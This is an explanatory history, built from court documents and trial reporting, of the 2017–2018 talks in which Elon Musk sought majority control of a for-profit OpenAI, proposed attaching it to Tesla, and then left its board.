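# Elon Musk's 2017–2018 bid to control OpenAI and attach it to Tesla

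## Why OpenAI's founders began to discuss a for-profit company, 2015 to August 2017

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was one of its founders and main early donors. In 2017 he and three other founders negotiated over creating a for-profit company to continue its work. Musk wanted to own more than half of the company's shares, initially control its board and be its chief executive. When those talks failed, he argued that OpenAI's best hope was to join Tesla, and in February 2018 he left the board. The details became public between 2024 and 2026, mostly because Musk sued OpenAI over its later move to a for-profit structure. He lost the case in May 2026.

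Musk negotiated with three of OpenAI's other co-founders: Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator; Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe; and Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher who had left Google. Shivon Zilis carried messages between Musk and the other three. She had advised OpenAI since 2016 and later sat on its board, according to *How Shivon Zilis Operated as Elon Musk's OpenAI Insider*. She is also the mother of four of Musk's children, which is relevant when judging her testimony.

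### A laboratory to set against Google

In May 2015, Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk, according to court documents quoted in The Standard's *Elon Musk trial against Sam Altman to reveal OpenAI power struggle*. He argued in an email on 25 May that nobody could stop the development of AI, so someone other than Google should develop it first. Google owned DeepMind, the London laboratory that Musk feared most. Testifying in 2026, Musk traced OpenAI's origins to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist", Fortune (2026) reported. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes an email in which Musk suggested the name "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

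OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on 11 December, with the goal of advancing digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman and Musk became co-chairs, Sutskever research director and Brockman chief technology officer. The announcement used the phrase "human-level AI" but not "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the term OpenAI now uses to state its mission. By the time it had 60 staff, OpenAI stated on its website that it meant to build safe AGI and spread the benefits widely. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in OpenAI (2025), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

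OpenAI's founders worried about money from the start. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. In November 2015, Musk told them this would sound "hopeless" compared with what Google or Facebook were spending, and proposed announcing $1 billion. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide," he wrote, in an email that OpenAI (2024) published in its March post *OpenAI and Elon Musk*. The founding announcement described the $1 billion as a joint commitment from a group that included Musk, Altman, Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI expected to spend "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

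In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) alleged that he had pledged the $1 billion himself. That is a loose reading of the email, in which he promised to cover a shortfall of unknown size. But he set no limit on the amount, and by OpenAI's count he gave less than $45 million in total.

### Why a nonprofit cannot sell shares

As a charity, OpenAI could accept gifts but had nothing to sell to investors. Its certificate of incorporation, attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry, did not allow it to have capital stock. Its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to charitable purposes, and none of its income or assets could go to the private benefit of a director, an officer or anyone else. If it closed, its remaining assets had to go to another charity or to government. A donor who gave $100 million would therefore get no vote and no claim on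 later profits. The directors controlled OpenAI and, under the bylaws, elected the board themselves. Of the four founders, the form lists only Musk and Altman as directors.

An ordinary American company, called a "C corp" in the emails, divides its ownership into shares. It can raise money by selling new ones to investors, who then share in the profits. Shareholders elect the directors, so whoever holds a majority of the votes can usually choose the board.

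A public benefit corporation can sell shares in the same way, but its charter also names a public purpose, which the directors must weigh against the owners' returns. OpenAI's current company is one. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General (2025), its directors must disregard the stockholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. The founders loosely called a public benefit corporation a "B-corp", and Altman seems to have introduced the idea. In notes of a September 2017 call, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk says he had "never even heard of a B-corp until sam brought it up".

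A nonprofit can also own shares in a company, and Altman and Musk discussed combining the two before OpenAI existed. In November 2015, Altman planned a Delaware nonprofit whose researchers would receive a salary and stock in Y Combinator. Musk replied on 20 November that this muddied people's incentives and wrote, "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit."

OpenAI (2024) opened *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, its December timeline, with that email as evidence that Musk had questioned the nonprofit from the beginning. The evidence is weaker than its placement suggests, because in another email from the same month, on The Verge's list, Musk proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", a tax-exempt charity that would keep any surplus revenue in reserve. He seems to have been thinking aloud, without a settled preference for a company.

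### The compute argument

In February 2016, Sutskever thought that AI needed ideas more than computers. He told Musk that large computer clusters were worth having, but that "they play a less important role" than top people. OpenAI could also get the computing it needed cheaply. In September 2016, Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of computing over three years for $10 million, and Musk objected to the promotional duties that came with the offer.

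By the summer of 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind, and he explained why in an update to Musk and Brockman on 12 June. In the past a big cluster let a laboratory run many experiments at once but could not speed up a single large one, so a university group could keep up with Google. New methods now allowed hundreds of GPUs, the graphics chips used to train neural networks, to work on a single experiment, which could be a hundred times bigger and take about as long as before. Sutskever estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had grown by a factor of 10 to 100, and he asked for ten times as many GPUs within one or two months. Musk replied the next morning that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

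Sutskever made a fuller case on 12 July in an email with the subject line "The business of building AGI". He argued that breakthroughs had come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments, so the speed of hardware limits what anyone can discover at a given time. He expected neural network hardware to become ten times faster each year for four or five years. In as little as four years, he thought, a single overnight run might use enough computing power to produce AGI, given the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments on that scale. He concluded that, with enough money, OpenAI had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

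At that point OpenAI had 600 GPUs. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had about 100,000, and Facebook's laboratory 15,000 to 20,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. He wanted the staff to grow from 55 to 200 by January 2020. He also wanted an "overwhelming hardware advantage", which he thought OpenAI could get through exclusive access to chips from a start-up called Cerebras. Spending on hardware would have to rise exponentially each year, but he believed AGI would ultimately need "less than $10B in hardware".

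Sutskever did not show how he arrived at the $10 billion, and some of his other forecasts in the same email were badly wrong, such as his expectation that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. In its March 2024 post, OpenAI wrote that the founders had all understood they would need "billions of dollars per year". In the emails it later published in support, the total for hardware across all years was below $10 billion. Both figures were far more than the nonprofit had raised.

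Little of this was urgent. Donors could have covered the $18 million needed for the coming year. The argument for selling shares rested on costs in later years and, to some extent, on a deal with Cerebras, because a corporation without stock can offer a start-up's owners little except cash.

### How the founders came round to a new structure

Musk's doubts about the nonprofit predated the compute argument and had a different cause. In December 2016 he wrote to associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that setting OpenAI up as a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because the "sense of urgency is not as high". This email, also on The Verge's list, is probably the best early evidence of what he thought, since he wrote it to people outside OpenAI about half a year before Sutskever presented the hardware costs to him.

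For Brockman and Sutskever, the question of a for-profit company seems to have grown out of the plan for Cerebras. On 12 July Brockman and Zilis exchanged messages about a "reverse merger", a deal that leaves the formal buyer under the other side's control. Brockman raised the idea with Musk the next day, and that night he sent Zilis notes saying the conversation had "turned into talking about structure". He wrote that Musk had told him a nonprofit was definitely right early on but "may not be the right one now", and that he and Sutskever agreed "for a number of reasons".

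Brockman's account of Musk's views is second-hand, but he wrote it the same day, for a reader who worked for Musk and could easily have checked it with him. Brockman also noted that Musk was about to go to Sun Valley to ask someone for a donation, so Musk had not yet given up on raising money from donors.

On 21 July Musk forwarded a newspaper article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. "Maybe another reason to change course." The word "another" suggests that they were already discussing a change. Brockman replied that he agreed completely and proposed a path: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit doing research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at an unspecified date. Musk answered that he had "a tentative game plan" to discuss at the weekend. He neither accepted nor rejected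 the for-profit, but this reveals little about his view because, if the time stamps are right, he replied within the same minute.

Altman's part in these discussions is less clear, because he did not receive the emails of 12 and 21 July. On 11 August, OpenAI's program beat leading human players at the one-against-one version of Dota 2, a video game normally played by teams of five. Musk had wanted such a result since early 2016, to show the field that OpenAI was "for real". That evening he wrote to Altman as well as Brockman and Sutskever: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." He asked them to meet or call the following afternoon.

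OpenAI presents the "next step" in Musk's email as forming the for-profit. In the legible part of the email, Musk did not say what the step was, but OpenAI's reading is very likely right, since the founders were arguing over shares and control by the end of August.

### Where the documents come from

Both sides released these papers during a lawsuit, and each chose what would help it. OpenAI published the first few emails in March 2024, about a week after Musk first sued (Fortune, 2024). Musk and Zilis (2024) filed a much larger set as exhibits with their *First Amended Complaint* of 14 November, in which Musk's AI company xAI was also a plaintiff. OpenAI answered a month later with its timeline, which added text messages between Brockman and Zilis. Musk's lawyers then obtained Brockman's private journal through discovery, when each party must hand over relevant documents, and quoted it in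 a filing. OpenAI published longer passages in January 2026. Trial exhibits followed from 29 April.

Both sides quoted the record selectively. Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted OpenAI remain an "essentially" philanthropic endeavour, but in the call notes that OpenAI published in reply, he asks how to get "from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp". OpenAI opened its timeline with Musk's "standard C corp" remark and left out the "pure play 501c3" email, which became public at the trial.

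The copies also differ slightly. In OpenAI's version of an email thread from 20 September 2017, all three replies are timed at 2:17 PM, but in the court's version they run into the next morning. The minute-by-minute order of the July messages may also be unreliable.

Redactions leave the larger gap. In OpenAI's copies, black bars cover two long passages at the end of Sutskever's email of 12 July, the lines after Brockman's three-stage plan of 21 July, and the opening of the "triggering event" email, just before Musk asks for the meeting.

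## The talks over shares, board seats and the chief executive post, August to October 2017

When the founders began discussing terms, they disagreed about who would control the new company. In late August 2017, Brockman and Sutskever went to Musk's estate south of San Francisco and proposed that the founders share control. Brockman described the meeting at the 2026 trial. According to TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*, Musk sat quietly for several minutes, said "I decline" and stormed around the table. Brockman thought Musk would hit him. As he left, Musk asked, "When will you be departing OpenAI?"

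Reports of the testimony differ on the condition Musk set for new funding. The Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that he said he would withhold it until matters were sorted out, while WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’* reported that he would do so until Brockman and Sutskever quit. Zilis phoned the two that night to tell them it was not over.

### Seven open questions

Zilis also spoke to Brockman and Sutskever over the last weekend of August. Just after midnight on Monday the 28th, she emailed Musk a list of seven questions that they were still thinking through:

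- whether Musk required absolute control in the short term
- how long his control would last
- how much time he would spend on the company
- what he would do with that time
- how his control should relate to the time he put in
- how to split the shares
- how much money to raise

Brockman and Sutskever were willing to let Musk run the company at first. Zilis thought they would accept him having "near full control", with an override for extreme cases, if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. Their one non-negotiable point, according to her email, quoted by The Verge, was "an ironclad agreement to not have any one person have absolute control of AGI". They wanted a guarantee that power would be distributed after the first two to three years, whatever happened to them or Altman.

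Musk replied seven minutes later. "This is very annoying," he wrote, and he asked Zilis to encourage them to go and start a company.

Later in August, Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's family office, told Musk that he had held back the usual quarterly donation of $5 million to OpenAI and asked whether to keep withholding it. Musk, OpenAI's largest donor, said yes, and he withheld his regular donations for the rest of the talks.

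### The share split

Brockman's instinct was to split the shares equally, and Zilis told Musk that she disagreed. DW reported that Altman testified that "an early number" from Musk was 90% of the equity. Neither side has published a 2017 email or message containing that figure.

By 4 September Musk had lowered his demands considerably. In text messages that day between Brockman and Zilis, one of them wrote that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60". OpenAI's December 2024 timeline attributes the line to Zilis, while a widely used online transcription of the emails attributes it to Brockman. OpenAI is probably right. The same writer seems to have earlier mentioned "your overrule provision", which was Brockman and Sutskever's idea, so Zilis was most likely writing to Brockman. This makes the line better evidence, because she worked for Musk and had no reason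 to exaggerate his demands.

Later in September Birchall sent Musk a table of proposed shareholdings. It gave Musk 51.20% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each, which left just under 16% for employees. Birchall described it as a tidier version of a table "that Ilya and Greg are proposing", so at some point in September Brockman and Sutskever were themselves proposing a majority stake for Musk. Their own stakes in the table were each more than a fifth the size of his, while Zilis had suggested in August that they should be only slightly more than a tenth. When Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk a share table that month, possibly the same one, he replied, "Guys, you are pushing too hard here."

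Musk justified seeking a majority stake partly on the grounds that his equity should reflect his position as OpenAI's biggest financial backer, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman accepted that Musk was offering a lot of money and "brand value", but felt his proposals ignored the work of the others.

The other reason Musk gave, according to OpenAI's timeline, was Mars. He said on one call that he did not care about equity personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city there. Brockman repeated the figure under oath. Both accounts come from Musk's opponents, and the published 2017 documents do not mention the $80 billion. If the account is accurate, Musk was thinking of a very valuable company, since a 51.20% stake is worth $80 billion only if the whole company is worth about $156 billion.

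### The board plan of 13 September

The founders were discussing fixed board seats for particular people or groups, instead of letting the shareholders elect the whole board. In the version Brockman and Zilis discussed on 4 September, Musk would always get three seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was more, and the board would hold all the power. One of them asked what power a percentage of the shares would then carry. They did not know whether the company would later move to an ordinary board.

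Sutskever then suggested a board of six, with three seats for Musk and one each for Brockman, Altman and himself, so that neither side could outvote the other. Musk answered at 12:40 AM on 13 September that he should have the right to appoint four directors, "not three". Common shareholders would elect the other three, who would in practice be Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk wrote that with four votes to three he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", "but this will change quickly".

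Musk expected the board to grow to 12 members, or more probably 16 if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world". Each new lead investor or ally would probably get a seat, and there would also be independent directors. On a board of 16, his four appointees would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his "min comfort level". All but one of the existing directors would have to agree to add or remove a director.

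If all four of Musk's appointees took their seats, the numbers would have been as follows.

| Directors on the board | Share held by Musk's four appointees | Votes needed to add or remove a director |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 6 |
| 8 | 50% | 7 |
| 9 | 44% | 8 |
| 12 | 33% | 11 |
| 16 | 25% | 15 |

One new director would have ended Musk's majority, but any two directors could have blocked the appointment. Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven for as long as he liked. Two of the other three founders could also have prolonged his majority by, for instance, rejecting a candidate they disliked. Even a board of eight could not have overruled him if a tie meant no action, as the 4 September messages assumed. The others would have needed a ninth director to outvote his four, and seven of the eight existing directors would have had to approve that person.

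The rule would also have kept Musk from packing the board with allies, since at least two of the other founders had to approve each new director. He had a practical reason to let the board grow, because the company would need far more money than he had given and large investors often want a seat. He seems to have thought of the four founders as one side. At 16 directors, he wrote, "we would have 7/16 votes", and if everyone else opposed them, "we should probably lose".

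Still, the plan did not oblige him to give up control. The email set no deadline, and if the directors could not agree on anyone new, Musk would stay in charge. In August, Brockman and Sutskever had asked for the opposite, a guarantee that power would be distributed after two or three years. Musk may well have meant his statement that control "will change quickly", but it was a prediction about his own choices.

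At the trial, Musk cited dilution, the shrinking of an owner's stake as a company issues new shares. "If I'm providing almost all the money here," he said, initial control "would make sense", but he would lose it as more investors came in, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that he compared this with Tesla, where he once had a majority and now has around 15%. OpenAI answered that he had offered no assurance that he would ever give up his board majority.

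Musk's argument is stronger on the shares than on the board. His 51.20% stake would have fallen below half once new investors owned about 2.5% of the company, if he bought no more shares. But this dilution would not have changed the split of board seats, which depended on a separate rule, and a board under his control would have decided when to sell new shares. The Tesla comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Musk still runs Tesla with a 15% stake.

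Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) described the plan as four seats for Musk on a 12-member board. That was the target, and it would not have given him a majority. The founders were arguing about the stage before the board reached that size, when he would have had one, and the description leaves that stage out.

Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not commit to that in a contract. "My belief is he wanted to have long-term control", Altman said (Quartz, 2026). Altman also told jurors about a "particularly hair-raising moment", when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died. By Altman's account, Musk said that he had not thought about it much, but "maybe I should pass it to my children". OpenAI had told a similar story in its January 2026 post. An offhand answer is weak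 evidence of a plan, but it suggests that Musk had not settled how his control would end.

### A registered company and two candidates to run it

The talks nevertheless seemed close to success. Musk ended his 13 September email by praising the "quality of discussion" and saying he had a really good feeling about the deal. He also texted Zilis and others that they should get going on the "OpenAI B Corp, as I promised Greg and Ilya". On Musk's instructions, Birchall set up a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., registered on 15 September. OpenAI points out that the name resembles SpaceX's full name, Space Exploration Technologies Corporation.

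The registration is strong evidence that Musk was ready to put OpenAI's work into a for-profit company, but it reveals little about the terms, which the founders were still negotiating. OpenAI wrote that Musk asked the others to check his references with people who had worked closely with him. One of these people pointed out that Musk's Mars ambitions had also begun as a philanthropic project and grown into a commercial one.

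Musk also wanted to be chief executive. The best evidence is what Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him on 20 September. They said he had told them he needed the post "so that everyone will know that you are the one who is in charge", although he had also said that he hated being a chief executive. Musk did not dispute this in his replies. Brockman testified that Altman was the only other candidate. Zilis had told Birchall in August that Brockman "100% doesn't want to run it", and that Musk wanted control "to prevent this from going squirrely".

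Brockman told the jury that another reason for resisting Musk was that he "did not and does not know AI", and they had not expected him to spend the time needed to get good at it. He recalled Musk dismissing an early chatbot by the OpenAI researcher Alec Radford as worse than "a kid on the internet". This account is convenient after ChatGPT's success, but the worry about Musk's time, at least, was genuine in 2017, since three of Zilis's seven questions concerned it.

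### "Honest Thoughts"

At 2:08 PM on 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", signed by himself and Brockman. They wrote that while considering their "final commitment" the day before, they had realised they had made a mistake by keeping several concerns to themselves for fear of harming the relationship or losing Musk and Altman as partners.

Their main concern was that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but they answered that his conduct in the negotiation, including his insistence on being chief executive, had shown how much absolute control mattered to him. They feared that he would choose to keep it as the company made real progress, whatever he intended at the time.

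Musk had apparently argued that their power to leave would protect them. They disagreed, arguing that once a company is on track to AGI, it matters more than any individual, so a resignation would change little. Musk worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared that worry, and for the same reason thought it a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to, when other structures would avoid the risk.

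They did not claim that Musk was planning this. Their argument depended only on his being able to keep control, and the board rules of 13 September support them on that point. They did not specify a replacement structure, and they offered to give up equity and make themselves "easily firable" so that they could keep working with him.

The email also criticised Altman. Brockman and Sutskever credited him with standing his ground on long-term control when they were ready to sweep the issue "under the rug", and called him a genuine counterbalance to Musk. But they said they had not been able to trust his judgement fully because they did not understand his "cost function", meaning what he was trying to achieve. They said his reasons for wanting the chief executive title had changed, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his political goals.

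They admitted that the prospect of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" had driven their own decisions. They said they had not pushed on control because they thought their equity was good enough. They also said they had not spoken their "full truth" and that this had damaged the talks. They asked all four founders to meet that day.

Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw". At the trial he explained that "they had gone back on what they had agreed on previously." He said he had concluded that they really wanted a for-profit in which they owned as much as possible.

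Musk's first claim is largely fair. Brockman and Sutskever had, by their own account, been about to commit when they reopened the central term. But Musk could hardly have been surprised by the objection itself, since Zilis had told him three weeks earlier that it was their one non-negotiable point. His second claim has some support in their admission about financial return, but it fits badly with their offer, in the same email, to give up their equity.

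OpenAI (2025) told the court that the other three "refused to bow to Musk's demands for control", but conceded in its timeline that they "came close to accepting Elon's terms".

### The end of the talks and the October terms

Musk replied that Brockman and Sutskever should either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would give no more money until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". At 3:08 PM he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table". Altman answered the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" These times come from the court's copy of the thread, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces.

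Musk never resumed the quarterly donations, though he went on paying for OpenAI's office space until 2020.

On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever would continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee they would not leave to do something else. Altman was happy to keep the nonprofit, but he had lost a lot of trust in the two of them and found their messages "childish at times". He planned to step away for ten days to decide how much he wanted to work with them.

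According to OpenAI's January 2026 post, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that the commitment Musk wanted was two more seats on the nonprofit's board, a promise from them not to quit for some period, and their signatures on a non-solicit agreement, which normally bars people who leave from recruiting their former colleagues. OpenAI is the only source for the full list, although Musk himself demanded a commitment to stay in his email of 20 September.

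Brockman and Sutskever considered the terms but never accepted them. They doubted that the nonprofit could raise enough money, and they noticed that Musk would remain free to start a competitor while they were tied to OpenAI. They had some reason to worry about one-sided terms, since that same month Musk told a Neuralink co-founder that he had "no problem if you pitch people at Open AI" to work at Neuralink. When asked about this at the trial, Musk said that people should have the right to work where they want.

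The two also asked Zilis whether a public benefit corporation with Musk was still possible. She said Musk had told her it could be, but not for six to nine months, while he focused on increasing production of Tesla's Model 3.

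## The proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla, and Musk's departure, late 2017 to December 2018

Tesla was using OpenAI's staff before the founders discussed shares. In early 2017, Musk asked OpenAI to send a team to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Brockman, Sutskever and two colleagues, Scott Gray and Andrej Karpathy, put significant time into it, according to OpenAI's January 2026 post. Brockman testified that the work lasted several months and was "not something we could say no to", according to The Verge's *Greg Brockman tells the court that while at OpenAI, he and three* (2026). Tesla got the help for free, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Brockman Rebuts Musk's Take On Startup's History, Recounts Secret Work For Tesla*.

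In June Karpathy moved to Tesla to run Autopilot. Brockman recalled Musk saying he had "an apology and a confession": he had offered Karpathy a job, and Karpathy had accepted.

This arrangement was awkward for a charity because one of its directors ran the company that received the free work. OpenAI now cites the episode as evidence that Musk "never truly treated OpenAI as an independent non-profit". But Brockman and Sutskever did the work themselves, so the episode mostly shows how hard they found it to refuse their main donor.

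### Versions of the Tesla plan

According to OpenAI, a few weeks after the equity talks failed, Musk told the others it was a happy accident that the for-profit had not been created, because it could never have raised enough money. He began pressing them to merge OpenAI into Tesla instead. Altman also testified that Musk saw joining Tesla as the best path, according to Lopatto's (2026) report from the courtroom.

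Musk wrote little of this down. Most of the detail comes from Zilis, who drafted plans for him, and from his chief of staff, Sam Teller.

The simplest version was a new laboratory inside Tesla, called TeslaAI in the messages, which did not require OpenAI to join. In late 2017 Zilis outlined an event to announce that Tesla was building what she called, with her own question mark, "a world-leading AI lab (?)" to rival Google, DeepMind and Facebook, according to the Financial Times' *Elon Musk tried to recruit Sam Altman for role at Tesla*.

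Zilis testified that a Tesla board seat for Altman was also "on the table" around late 2017. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026) described it as something Musk considered, while Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) wrote that he offered it. The best evidence is a text in which Teller told Altman that Musk "remains very open to you joining the Tesla board as part of this". That reads like an offer conditional on OpenAI coming to Tesla. Teller added that Musk was "committed to building a stronger AI team within Tesla" however the talks ended. Altman told the jury he took this as a "lightweight threat".

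In early 2018 Zilis drew up nine scenarios for reaching AGI, most of them centred on Tesla. In one, OpenAI would become a public benefit corporation owned by Tesla. In two others, Tesla's AI work would be run by Altman or by Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Zilis considered Hassabis "just amoral" and open to Musk's influence.

The list was brainstorming, so an item on it is weak evidence of what Musk wanted. The evidence for the subsidiary is stronger. According to Techzine's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Zilis testified that Musk proposed it and that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused.

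The plan's main attraction was money. "Tesla solves the funding issue immediately," Zilis wrote in an email that Robertson and colleagues quoted. In its December 2024 timeline, OpenAI recalled that it would have had a billion-dollar budget "right away", rising exponentially. The emails published with the timeline do not contain that figure. The closest match is in Brockman's private notes from November 2017, where Musk boasts that he could raise $1 billion for Tesla in a week, "and have you seen that company's financials?" OpenAI may be remembering a firm promise or something closer to that boast.

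Zilis saw secrecy as another advantage of attaching OpenAI to Tesla. She wrote that Brockman and Sutskever had not understood the benefits of "burying this in Tesla for stealth advantage". Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*, took this to mean that Tesla would not have open-sourced the work. Zilis defended the idea in court, saying that all four founders believed they should avoid setting off an arms race early in AGI development.

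### The coin offering and Musk's two paths

Meanwhile, the nonprofit was trying to raise money on its own as its costs rose. According to an estimate in an email of 12 January 2018, shown during testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, OpenAI would use up three years' worth of discounted Microsoft computing in 18 months.

One idea was an initial coin offering (ICO), in which an organisation sells new digital tokens to the public. Zilis later described the plan as an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", which suggests buyers would have received a claim on future computing power. OpenAI wrote in January 2026 that the offering was meant to raise $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary. It also wrote that Musk supported the plan in mid-January 2018 and told the others at that time that they had solved their long-term funding problem.

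If so, Musk approved another for-profit structure four months after the equity talks collapsed. But the published emails barely support this. On 21 January Altman warned him that some of OpenAI's safety staff had "a lot of concerns" about the offering, and said he wanted to consult the whole team in confidence. Musk replied "Absolutely", but he may have been endorsing only the consultation.

Ten days later, on 31 January, Musk rejected the plan for a coin offering. That afternoon Karpathy had sent him a count of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Google had 83, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had 20 to 30 each. Karpathy called the count an imperfect measure because not every company prioritised publishing. Forty-two minutes later Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever and wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure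 relative to Google". He also wrote that a coin offering would cause a "massive loss of credibility" for everyone involved.

Musk saw only two ways forward, "a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla AI", and perhaps both at once. Expanding OpenAI, he said, would take far more donations and "highly credible people" on its board, which he called very weak. If nothing changed, he said he would cut his involvement to almost nothing and say so publicly.

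According to the January 2018 summary in OpenAI's timeline, Musk said OpenAI would certainly fail "unless we merged into Tesla". This misdescribes his email of 31 January, which did not mention a merger and included a bigger OpenAI funded by donors as one of two paths. But he did call Tesla the only path the next morning, about fourteen hours later, after hearing from Karpathy again.

Brockman answered that night that "the best future will come from a major expansion of OpenAI". He wanted to go from 100 staff at the end of 2018 to 900 two years later, and to build custom hardware and a very large data centre. He reported an appetite for donations but a "very large appetite" for investments, which a nonprofit could not accept. He still urged that they try their "best to remain a non-profit", and said Altman was working on a way to raise money without a public offering. He also said he respected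 Musk's decision on the coins, and that it matched "the evolution of our own thinking".

### Karpathy's case for Tesla

Five minutes after writing to the founders, Musk asked Karpathy what he thought made sense. Karpathy had worked for Tesla for about seven months, and his programme there stood to gain if OpenAI's researchers joined it. He replied just before midnight.

He began with costs. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing, and he guessed it now spent about $500 million a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had earned about $20 billion in 2016, so it could pay for DeepMind with about 2.5% of its profits even if DeepMind earned nothing. Google also had other AI groups and its own chips.

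He then argued that computing power would be necessary for AGI and might be sufficient. The core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, he said, and anyone could copy a published improvement almost immediately. In his view, OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not reach Google's scale, and continuing to publish its research might make things worse by helping Google for free.

He thought turning OpenAI into a for-profit would probably attract a lot of investment. But he also thought that building a product from scratch would take years and distract from research, and that investors might push the company in the wrong direction.

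This led him to conclude that "the most promising option" was for OpenAI to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". He compared the plan to a rocket. Tesla had already built the first stage, which was the Model 3's supply chain, onboard computer and internet connection. The second stage would be full self-driving, which OpenAI's expertise could speed up and which he expected to work in about two to three years. Tesla would then sell many more cars and trucks and use the revenue to pay for AI research "at the appropriate scale". He saw no other route to "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade".

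Karpathy made a strong case for large amounts of computing but a much weaker one for Tesla. His plan would bring in money only after OpenAI's researchers had helped to solve self-driving, so it did not fix the funding problem "immediately", as Zilis had put it. Tesla was also losing money at the time. His worry about investors applied equally to Tesla, which already had public shareholders.

Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever at 3:52 AM on 1 February, writing, "Andrej is exactly right." He and Karpathy thought Tesla was "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google", although its chances were small too. Karpathy had introduced the Tesla option with "as I mentioned earlier", and OpenAI dates Musk's campaign for a merger to the previous autumn. The email was therefore a fuller argument, from an employee Musk had consulted, for something he already wanted.

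### Why the others refused

Brockman and Sutskever had raised one objection to involving Tesla months before, in their "Honest Thoughts" email of 20 September 2017. They expected that, if the founders bought the chip start-up Cerebras, Musk would do it through Tesla, and they objected that Tesla had a duty "to maximize shareholder return, which is not aligned with OpenAI's mission". They listed this among their "smaller concerns", but they were discussing a single purchase, and the problem is much larger if Tesla is acquiring the whole laboratory. Under Karpathy's plan, the researchers' first job would have been to help sell cars.

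A public benefit subsidiary would have only partly answered this objection, because Tesla, as its owner, would have elected its directors. Musk ran Tesla, so the arrangement also revived the dispute over his control that had ended the September talks.

Some of the founders were willing to consider working with Tesla. In Brockman's November notes, Altman could "imagine a way that works", depending on how much OpenAI came to rely on Tesla. Sutskever did not want Tesla to be their only strategy. Brockman wrote that they would have preferred a public benefit corporation, "but we prefer the non-profit to tesla".

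At the trial Sutskever gave a more personal reason, saying that being absorbed into Tesla "would kill a dream". The founders also doubted Musk's grasp of AI. In February 2018 Zilis emailed Teller that they all thought Musk "an incredible human being" who "really hasn't done his homework" on it, and that this worried them about working with him. Her email is good evidence of their doubts because she was reporting an unwelcome opinion to Musk's chief of staff.

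### The departure

Musk told OpenAI's staff at a meeting on 20 February 2018 that he was leaving. By OpenAI's account, he encouraged them to find their own way to raise billions of dollars a year, and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla because he thought only Tesla could get that much funding. Brockman likewise testified that Musk announced he would pursue AI at Tesla, according to The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*.

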